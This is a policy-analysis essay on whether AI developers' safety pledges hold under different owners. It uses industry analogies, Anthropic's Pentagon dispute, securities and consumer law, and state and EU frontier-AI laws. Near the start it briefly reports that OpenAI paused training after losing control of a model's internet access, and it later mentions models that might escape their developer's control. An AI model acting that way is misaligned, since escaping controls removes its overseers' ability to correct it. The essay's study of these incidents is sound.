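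OpenAI's eleven-day training pause is the best example so far of a leading developer accepting a delay for safety, and OpenAI is an unlisted company. Losing that much training time would have hurt OpenAI in such a close race. But the pause did not have to interrupt sales of existing models, and it followed a specific failure that OpenAI could fix. A pause pledge may require a company to wait months for safeguards that nobody has invented. The account also comes from OpenAI, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it resumed training because the models were safe or because waiting longer would have put it too far behind.

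The pause also does not show that the foundation's oversight works, because any management might stop training after losing control of a model's internet access, if only to avoid a worse incident. The committee's power would matter most if the committee used it to halt a release that Altman wanted.

### xAI and Z.ai before and after their owners changed

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the AI Safety Index between December 2025 and July 2026. The index's evidence ends on June 3, before SpaceX's shares began trading, so the stock-market listing cannot explain the fall.

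It is also hard to blame SpaceX's purchase of xAI for xAI's result in the index. The public outcry over Grok's sexual images of real people, which counted against xAI, began around the turn of the year, before SpaceX confirmed the deal on February 2. The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators to the index, on major safety incidents and military use, and xAI was open to criticism on both.

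The drop in rank exaggerates the change. In December xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek all had a D, so a small loss of points could move a company several places. xAI's score in July was 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-.

The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure that tied a crossed danger threshold to a release decision. If SpaceX's new shareholders have an effect, it could appear in a later index as a change in either area, for example if xAI adopted such a procedure.

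Z.ai's case is simpler because it lacked the most important practice, a safety framework, both before and after its listing. The reviewers also found no clear governance structure and no channel for employees to report concerns, though they considered Z.ai more open than other Chinese developers. They described its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" toward the dangers of highly advanced AI. Its new investors may not have asked for stronger safety practices, or the five months between the listing and the index's cutoff may have been too short for them to get any.

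### What a before-and-after comparison needs

Comparing a company with its own past does not remove the effect of events that change the whole industry at the same time. To deal with those, researchers subtract the change at a similar company whose owner stayed the same. If A is the company that changed owner and B the comparison, the estimated effect is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

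The index's letter grades, converted to points, show how much depends on the choice of B.

| Developer | Change of owner between editions | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | SpaceX bought it | D (1.0) | F (0) | −1.0 |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong | D (1.0) | D- (0.7) | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek | None known | D (1.0) | F (0) | −1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | D- (0.7) | D- (0.7) | 0 |
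| Meta | None | D (1.0) | D+ (1.3) | +0.3 |

The estimated effect of Z.ai's listing is a gain of 0.7 points when DeepSeek is the comparison and a loss of 0.3 when Alibaba Cloud is. Both comparison companies are Chinese developers known for open models, so neither is an obviously better choice. For xAI, the estimate is zero with DeepSeek as the comparison and −1.3 with Meta. Researchers would normally check which companies' scores had moved in parallel for several years beforehand, but the index is only in its fourth edition.

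The method also needs a clear date for the change, and Anthropic's listing doesn't have one. The company sent regulators its draft documents on June 1 and must have started preparing earlier. If it altered its safety practices in anticipation, a comparison that starts on November 19 would count those changes as conduct under the old owners. Some of the pressure will also come later, because employees other than the founders could sell only up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, and most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

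Above all, researchers need cases where keeping a pledge was costly. By December 5, Anthropic had been listed for 16 days. If a serious conflict between safety and revenue arises about once a year, the chance of at least one in that time is about 4 percent. A single kept promise would also be weak evidence, because a company that keeps only 60 percent of its costly promises would probably keep that one too. The chance that such a company keeps every promise falls below 5 percent only after six promises, which would take six years at one conflict a year.

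OpenAI would be a fairly good comparison for Anthropic over that period because it is also an American public benefit corporation, is similarly capable, and is still unlisted. That comparison will last only until OpenAI revives its plans to list. The first useful observation could come sooner, if Anthropic reaches the threshold it warned investors about. Outsiders could then see whether Anthropic applies the extra safety rules in its policy or publishes a new version of the policy first.

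## When a careful firm leaves a market, who takes its place

A developer that keeps a pledge may have to stop selling something that customers still want. If another company sells it instead, the pledge protects the public less than the developer's own record suggests. If that company is also less careful, the pledge may do more harm than good. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from factories, coal companies and soybean farms, though AI developers have also left a few markets.

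### The replacement rate

The replacement rate, r, is the share of the output a withdrawing firm gives up that other firms then supply. Suppose a firm gives up Q units of output. Each unit caused an amount of harm L, and each unit from the firms that take its place causes an amount E. The harm was Q × L before the withdrawal and is r × Q × E afterward, so withdrawing lowers the total only if

r < L / E

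For example, if a firm gives up 100 units that each caused 1 unit of harm, and other firms replace 60 percent of them with a product that is twice as harmful, total harm rises from 100 to 120. The break-even replacement rate is 50 percent, so the withdrawal would have reduced harm if other firms had replaced fewer than 50 units. If their product were no more harmful than the original, any replacement rate below 100 percent would reduce harm.

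Output counts as replacement only if a rival produces it because the firm withdrew. If the rival would have sold 50 units anyway, those units don't count.

Supply and demand determine how much of the gap other firms fill. When a firm withdraws, the price tends to rise, which leads other suppliers to expand and some buyers to do without. Suppose a group of firms with a share m of the market gives up part of its output. If a 1 percent rise in price leads the remaining suppliers to expand by e percent and buyers to cut their purchases by d percent, then approximately

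r = (1 − m)e / ((1 − m)e + d)

The table uses invented values of 2 for e and 1 for d.

| Share of the market that withdraws together | Replacement rate | How harmful replacements can be, relative to the original, before withdrawal backfires |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 60% | 44% | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 17% | 6 times |

Other firms replace little of the lost supply when most of the market withdraws together, when the remaining suppliers lack the money, equipment or skill to expand, or when buyers can easily do without the product.

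### Polluting plants that changed owners

A company under pressure over a dirty factory can clean it up, close it or sell it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, found that pressure mainly led companies to sell. They measured pressure with an index that included recent environmental scandals, pension fund holdings, coverage by ratings agencies and local politics. A rise of one standard deviation in the index made a company 54 percent more likely to sell a polluting plant. The likelihood of closing plants or reducing their pollution rose by 9 to 31 percent.

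Duchin and colleagues then used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow 1,105 plants sold in 888 deals between 2000 and 2020. Their 2022 working paper compares releases of each chemical at these plants with releases at plants that were not for sale. In one of the strictest comparisons, releases at the sold plants rose by about 2 percent relative to the others. The margin of error makes a relative fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely.

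The sold plants stayed open as long as similar plants did, so the sellers were not simply getting rid of obsolete factories. Neither the buyers nor the sellers reduced pollution at their other plants. In terms of the test, the replacement rate was close to 1 and the new owners were about as harmful as the old ones, so the public gained nothing.

Sellers' environmental ratings rose by 160 percent on average, which exaggerates the change because the average rating was close to zero. In the working paper, the increase was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A seller's chance of facing an EPA enforcement action fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 7 percent. Sellers also talked more about their improved environmental policies on calls with investors.

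Many of the buyers already did business with the sellers as suppliers, customers or joint venture partners. Xu explained in Moist (2025), *The Pollution Shell Game*, that losing a plant disrupts production, so a company looks for a friendly buyer and keeps buying the plant's output. The company's supply chain stays much the same even though it no longer owns the plant.

Plants tended to move to owners that faced less scrutiny and pressure, but almost half of the buyers were listed companies. In the working paper, 54 percent of buyers were private, compared with 46 percent of sellers. The later estimate of the gap is 5.5 percentage points. Buyers were also about 5 percentage points less likely than sellers to have a rating for environmental and social conduct, and more likely by about the same amount to have their headquarters in a county that voted Republican.

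The study provides little evidence about whether private owners run plants better or worse. Shive and Forster found that independent private companies emitted a third less greenhouse gas than listed ones. Even if the same were true of toxic chemicals, a shift of 8 percent of plants from listed to private owners would lower average releases by less than 3 percent, too little for this study to detect. Duchin and colleagues also left out private equity funds and other financial buyers, so the results don't apply to them.

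Companies with more dispersed ownership were more likely to respond to pressure by selling their polluting assets. This complicates Kwok and colleagues' prediction that more dispersed ownership usually makes a company more careful. Small shareholders may want less pollution but settle for a sale that only moves it to another owner, because they can't easily tell such a sale from a real reduction.

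An AI developer could do something similar by licensing a risky model to a partner under less scrutiny. Character.AI's chatbots went to a little-known owner in a bankruptcy sale instead of being shut down.

### Coal companies that lost their banks

When a bank stops lending to a coal company, the company has to find another lender. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found that many coal companies couldn't. The banks that had promised to restrict or end coal financing had previously provided about 60 percent of the industry's debt.

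Green and Vallee scored the strictness of each bank's policy and recorded which banks each coal company had relied on before the policies existed. Companies whose usual banks adopted strict policies had more trouble borrowing. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the policies cut a company's annual borrowing by 20 percent. They found little sign that other banks or new shareholders replaced the lost funding. Small companies, mining companies and those that did little besides coal suffered most.

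Whitehaven Coal, an Australian producer, illustrates how long this can take. In 2020 its finance chief said that "our banking relationships are strong". By 2023 the same executive was complaining that it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside money.

Power plants whose owners were more exposed to bank exit policies were more likely to close, and those that stayed open emitted less. The 2024 version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions between 2015 and 2021, and the journal version lowered the estimate to 0.62 gigatons. That is small next to the roughly 15 gigatons of carbon dioxide that burning coal emits each year, but it shows that the banks that left were far from fully replaced.

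Earlier attempts to cut off companies' funding had achieved much less. When the US Justice Department pressed a few banks to drop certain kinds of business, the affected companies fully replaced the loans elsewhere. Some banks had also promised to stop financing mines that remove mountaintops to reach coal, but other researchers found no evidence that those banks reduced their lending. Green and Vallee say the results for coal as a whole were stronger because many banks took part and followed their own policies.

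Coal also depends heavily on borrowed money. New mines and power plants are expensive, take decades to pay for themselves, and often need a lender that knows the business well. A company that can fund itself from its profits is much less vulnerable if banks stop lending.

Building frontier AI also takes enormous amounts of money, but a developer that pauses may be easier to replace than the banks that left coal. Those banks withdrew their money, while the developer may leave scarce resources for its rivals to use. If it cancels its leases on computing power, a competitor can rent the same chips. Its researchers may also move to companies that are still training new models. The replacement rate would be lower if the developer kept its chips and staff and used them for safety research, but that would make the pause more expensive.

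### The Amazon soy moratorium

In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the main soybean traders in the Brazilian Amazon agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land. They handled about 90 percent of the region's crop, so a farmer who cleared forest to plant soy had few other buyers.

*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) compares land suitable for soy in the Amazon with unsuitable land there and with land in the neighboring Cerrado savanna, before and after the moratorium began. It estimates that the moratorium cut deforestation on soy-suitable land by 35 percent over its first decade, saving about 18,000 square kilometers of forest. The uncertainty is large, about 9,000 square kilometers in either direction.

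According to UC Santa Barbara's *Success in the Amazon*, annual soy production in the region kept growing, from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, mostly on land that farmers had cleared earlier. The traders stayed in the market but changed their conditions for buying, which cost them far less than giving up Amazon soy altogether.

The agreement had no clear effect where nobody monitored the farms and landowners had not registered their property. Where both safeguards existed, the annual deforestation rate fell by about 1.5 percentage points. The traders relied on government satellite data and a public land registry for much of this, so their voluntary promise depended on public institutions.

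Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant increase in clearing just outside the protected area, but their method could not rule out effects farther away. In *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022) simulated world farming to look for those effects. They estimated that the moratorium prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing in the Amazon between 2011 and 2016, but that 53 percent of that clearing moved to other parts of Brazil and 3 percent moved abroad. If a hectare of forest is worth about the same everywhere, the replacement rate was 0.56 and 44 percent of the benefit remained.

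That rate was possible under an agreement covering 90 percent of the Amazon soy trade because farmers had other places to expand. Only 10 percent of Brazil's forests were in municipalities where the committed traders bought at least three-quarters of the soy.

A pledge can also fail because the companies that keep it give up very little. In Indonesia, palm oil companies largely kept their promises not to clear forest, according to *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance* (2026), but deforestation was no lower than at companies without such promises. Brazilian meat-packers influenced the ranches they bought from directly, but cattle from other ranches still reached them through intermediaries, as *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* explains. Overall deforestation hardly changed.

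The soy moratorium ended because governments punished companies for taking part. Brazil's major soy-growing states withdrew tax benefits from traders that applied stricter rules than the law required, and the major traders left the agreement in January 2026. Sá Pessoa (2026) reports in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* that the court upheld those state laws in August but also ruled that the voluntary agreement was constitutional. One forecast puts the additional forest loss at up to 1.4 million hectares over the next decade. In *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) also expect the collapse to discourage other companies from making similar promises.

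### Project Maven and facial recognition

Project Maven, a Pentagon program started in 2017, uses machine learning to identify objects in drone video. Google was an early contractor. After thousands of its employees signed a protest letter, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

Other companies soon took over the work. Anduril, a venture-backed defense startup, had a Maven contract by March 2019, when Google's was about to end. Press reports in December 2019 described Palantir, also venture-backed at the time, as Google's successor. Amazon and Microsoft, both publicly traded, won Maven work too. Google had given the Pentagon about nine months' notice, so its departure probably caused little delay.

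It is much harder to judge whether the new suppliers were more harmful, because most of the work is secret. Google itself later removed the ban on weapons from its principles, in February 2025, and its executives cited the global competition for leadership in AI.

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three listed companies stepped back from facial recognition within four days. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its product and later extended it indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until Congress passed a law regulating it.

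The three companies gave up little business. Microsoft said it had not been selling facial recognition to US police departments, and Amazon had few known police customers. Many departments used specialist suppliers such as NEC, which is listed in Tokyo, or Idemia, which the private equity firm Advent International controlled. Others used Clearview AI, an unlisted startup that had copied billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them.

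Before June 2020, hundreds of police agencies had already used Clearview, which looks like the less careful entrant that critics of withdrawal worry about. Most of its business therefore did not replace anything the three companies gave up, and its later growth might have happened even if they had stayed.

In November 2021 Facebook shut down the system that recognized people in users' photos and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. No competitor replaced the service, because it depended on Facebook's own photos and accounts. Legal pressure probably influenced the shutdown, since the company had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle a privacy lawsuit in Illinois. Facebook's parent, Meta, brought facial recognition back in 2024 for narrower purposes, such as detecting scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces.

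| Case | Who withdrew | Who supplied the market afterward | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven (2018) | Google (listed parent) | Palantir and Anduril (venture-backed); Amazon and Microsoft (listed) | Starting within about nine months |
| Police facial recognition (2020) | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft (listed) | Clearview AI (venture-backed); NEC (listed); Idemia (private equity) | Already selling |
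| Facebook photo recognition (2021) | Meta (listed) | Nobody | Not replaced |
| Pentagon contract (2026) | Anthropic (venture-backed) | OpenAI (venture-backed, nonprofit control); xAI (part of SpaceX, then unlisted) | Within days |

The table shows no consistent pattern of unlisted companies replacing listed ones. Listed companies were among the suppliers for both Project Maven and police facial recognition. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic was unlisted when it lost the contract, and Google, which has a listed parent, also held a Pentagon contract.

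### The Pentagon contract Anthropic lost

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it already had other suppliers when its dispute with Anthropic began. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused on February 26.

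OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. OpenAI announced its agreement within days of Anthropic's refusal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it reflected similar principles on domestic surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. The difference in harm between Anthropic and OpenAI as suppliers therefore depends on contract terms and military practice that outsiders can't fully see.

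The Pentagon switched suppliers, and on March 3 Hegseth also determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", a label officials had normally reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had also told federal agencies to stop working with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions.

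| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the wider government ban |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the Pentagon's label |
| Late August | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Ruled that the designation was unlawful |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld Claude's exclusion from Pentagon systems, 2–1 |

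After the April decision, Anthropic could still work with other government agencies, MeriTalk reported. Defense contractors could use Claude, but not for Pentagon work. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that if the government didn't trust Claude, it could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly and feared Anthropic would draw "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

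Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, concluded that the government had retaliated against a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labeling it a risk. A Pentagon official responded that the label still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. In September the appeals court found "ample support" for excluding Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was weighing its options after that ruling.

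Anthropic stood to lose much more than one contract. Its executives said the label could cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damage its reputation, CGTN (2026) reported. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

Government goodwill normally gives a company a reason to keep its pledges. But Anthropic lost goodwill by keeping one, much as Brazil's soy traders lost tax benefits. In both cases a government penalized companies for being stricter than the law. Going public might not have changed this, since the Pentagon was acting as both a customer and a regulator. But public shareholders might have pressed Anthropic harder to accept the Pentagon's terms once they saw what the company could lose by refusing.

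Anthropic could not keep selling to the Pentagon under its old limits. It had to accept any lawful use or leave, so the effect of its refusal should be judged against accepting any lawful use. If Claude and its replacements would have been about equally harmful under those terms, the refusal prevented harm only to the extent that the Pentagon replaced Claude slowly or incompletely.

Other models were available almost immediately, so the replacement rate was probably high. But the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude and continued to seek Anthropic's help, which suggests that the substitutes were imperfect. The dispute also drew public attention to military uses of AI that might otherwise have been settled quietly in contracts, a benefit the replacement rate doesn't capture.

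### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

AI developers often defend building a dangerous system by arguing that a less careful company would otherwise build it. Jared Kaplan used similar reasoning to defend dropping Anthropic's pause pledge, and safety frameworks include it in clauses that depend on what competitors do. The argument is sometimes correct, as in the example with 100 units, where the careful firm does less harm by staying in the market.

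The existence of a more reckless rival is not enough to justify a careful firm's staying in the market. The rival would also have to build more because the careful firm stopped. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster this year and its rival has a 2 percent chance. If both continue, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3 percent. If the careful developer stops and its rival carries on as before, the chance falls to 2 percent. Stopping increases the overall risk only if it raises the rival's risk by about half, to more than about 3 percent.

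The risk from a rival could rise that much if it gained the careful developer's customers, chips and researchers and used them to build a more dangerous model sooner. The risk could also fall, because the leading developer gives its rivals results to copy and a reason to hurry, and they might slow down if that developer stopped. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The argument also assumes that the developer stays careful while it competes. If the developer is half as harmful as its likely replacement, withdrawal reduces harm only when the replacement rate is below 0.5. If it cuts safeguards to keep up and becomes 90 percent as harmful, withdrawal reduces harm at any rate below 0.9. A company can therefore weaken its own case for staying each time it loosens a pledge for competitive reasons.

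The best reason for a careful developer to stay may be that it can make its rivals safer, an effect the simple test leaves out. For example, other developers followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks. But rivals can also copy bad habits, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI followed Anthropic in adding exceptions based on competitors' conduct.

How quickly rivals fill the gap also matters, because even a temporary gap may provide useful time. If rivals need six months to match a withheld model, they replace only three-quarters of its use over two years. Their version would have to be more than a third more harmful for withholding the model to backfire over that period. The delay itself would have little value, though, unless developers or governments used it to prepare.

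In its loosest form, the argument lets a company justify any conduct slightly less harmful than its rivals' by assuming that they would replace everything it gave up. A company that causes 99 units of harm can point to a rival that would cause 100. Several developers can make this argument at once, each believing that it is the careful one, although they cannot all be right.

Even if every developer estimates its own replacement rate correctly, the industry can reach a bad result. With the values in the earlier table, if a company with a fifth of the market withdrew alone, rivals would replace 62 percent of its output. If all five companies of that size withdrew together, no established supplier would remain to replace them. A high replacement rate is therefore a reason to recruit other companies to a pledge as well as a reason not to act alone. The coal banks and soy traders achieved more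 than isolated companies could because so many of them took part.

A developer that relies on this argument could make it possible to check by stating, before it releases a model, what kind of rival it expects to fill the gap, how soon, and why the rival's version would be more dangerous. Outsiders could later see whether rivals reached the same capability on that schedule. The comparison would be imperfect, because the release itself might have helped rivals catch up. But if no rival had a comparable model two years later, the developer probably overestimated how easily others could replace it.

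## Making pledges hold whoever owns the firm

A safety pledge protects the public more reliably if a new owner cannot cancel it and a less careful newcomer cannot undercut it. Courts, legislators, other developers and suppliers can all penalize a developer that breaks its pledge. Each has more influence over some types of owner than others, and a new developer can often avoid these penalties by staying small or making no pledge.

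### Liability for false safety claims

US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about facts that matter to them. People who buy shares in an initial public offering can sue over a false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive, but later buyers have to prove intent or recklessness.

Boeing, a listed company, paid $200 million in 2022 to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case over a false safety claim. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing had assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that an internal review had already identified a safety problem in the flight-control software. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the findings. An AI developer would take a similar risk if it announced that a model had passed a test the model had failed.

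The general ban on securities fraud also covers unlisted shares. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a venture-backed shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers were entering by hand. That claim concerned what the product could do, but the same rule would apply to a false safety claim.

However, investors in unlisted companies find it harder to sue as a group. Courts presume that buyers of a listed share relied on its market price, and therefore on any lie that affected the price. Buyers of unlisted shares usually must each show that they relied on the lie. A founder who is a developer's only funder has no outside investors to mislead, so securities law hardly affects such an owner.

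Promises about the future carry less legal risk for a company than statements of fact. "We will pause if our safeguards are inadequate" is fraudulent only if the company did not mean it when it made the promise. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to make its pledges vague.

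A company that warns of risks in its prospectus is not thereby obliged to act cautiously. If a developer warns that its models could help criminals or escape its control, and that later happens, investors cannot easily complain that the company hid the risk. The warning protects the company from its shareholders but does not protect anyone else, because securities law regulates what companies tell investors, and a company may take almost any lawful risk that it has honestly described. Ortutay gives the example of Google, which put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus without making the motto legally binding.

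Warning of a risk can be misleading if the harm has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of user data as only a possibility after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already misused it. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but left it standing in November 2024. A developer that warned of a possible loss of control while concealing an actual one could face a similar lawsuit. It could avoid the lawsuit by disclosing the incident, without changing how it trained its models.

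Consumer-protection law depends less on who owns the company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against deceptive claims by almost any business that sells to the public. In 2024 Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, an unlisted company that had advertised an error rate below one in 100,000 for AI that summarizes patients' medical records. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company denied the allegation.

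Two cases in 2025 tested companies' claims about their AI products, although neither concerned a frontier safety framework. In May a federal judge let most of the Setzer family's lawsuit against Character.AI proceed, including a claim of deceptive trade practices, but the parties settled before trial. In December California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its driver-assistance system deceptively under the name "Autopilot". It threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars unless the company changed its marketing. Character.AI was venture-backed and Tesla is listed, so laws against deceptive business practices could be used against both kinds of company.

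Consumer law is poorly suited to enforcing a pause pledge. A false claim normally violates it only if the claim is likely to influence customers, and few people choose a chatbot because its developer signed safety commitments in Seoul. A new developer can also avoid liability for false safety claims by making none. Severe penalties for broken promises would make this the safest legal strategy unless companies were required to make promises.

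### Laws that turn pledges into duties

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act already regulates general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers developers one way to comply.

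| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Training computation that triggers the rules | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |
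| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws became milder before they took their final form. The California Assembly's analysis records that legislators reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million and added an exception for false statements developers made reasonably and in good faith. In New York, the amendments cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The version New York legislators passed in June 2025 also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not.

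The state fines are tiny for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. At that rate of revenue, the European maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion. The state laws may deter developers mainly through publicity and the risk of further lawsuits.

SB 53 also makes breaches easier to detect. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases, and may not prevent covered employees from reporting serious dangers. These rules don't depend on the type of owner. They could matter most at unlisted companies, where fewer investors and analysts are looking for problems.

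But a developer writes its own framework and may revise it. California requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promised in its framework to pause would break the law if it ignored the promise, but it could legally remove the promise first. Anthropic also keeps its legally required framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so its most ambitious promises may not be legally enforceable.

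Vague wording can also make a framework hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied the allegation, saying it had intended to require those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods.

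The EU code comes closer to an enforceable pause pledge. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that refuse must still show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. The signatories included listed, venture-backed and founder-controlled companies, so none of these ownership types seems to have prevented a company from signing.

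The public may learn less from the European rules than from California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires developers to publish reports on their websites, while the AI Act requires them to report directly to regulators. Mistral could therefore satisfy European officials without publishing the framework it promised in Seoul.

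### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

Whether a developer meets the $500 million revenue threshold in the two state laws depends partly on who owns it. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, potentially including major investors. A new AI lab inside a large company would therefore have to publish a framework immediately. An independent lab with the same model but little revenue would only have to publish a simpler transparency report for each new frontier model, even if it had raised billions from investors.

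The laws have no general exemption for foreign companies. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. The EU rules cover any company that puts a model on the European market. Regulators have leverage over a foreign developer with offices or paying customers in these places, but little power over one that only posts its model weights online.

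Developers can't escape the state laws just by releasing a model's weights. The AI Act excuses some open-source models from paperwork, but not those that pose the most serious risks. More often, open-weight developers avoid these laws because they use less computing power. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters used per word fragment × word fragments of training text

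DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. V3 competed with the leading American models of the time while staying well below both thresholds.

### Federal bills

The United States had no federal law on frontier AI safety in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

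The three are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

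A power to block a model would work even if the developer rewrote its pledge or never made one. It would be a much larger change than SB 53, which enforces each company's own rules. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Any of the federal bills would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

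### Joint limits on AI progress

Developers could also agree on limits without waiting for Congress. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

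They suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, before later training teaches it to hold conversations or solve problems. If a model typically assigns the correct next word fragment a probability p, its perplexity is 1/p. A model that assigns it a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that assigns it a 50 percent chance has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

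Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own figures the week before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded with his company's figures on December 4, so an unlisted company and a listed one had both disclosed commercially sensitive information within about two weeks.

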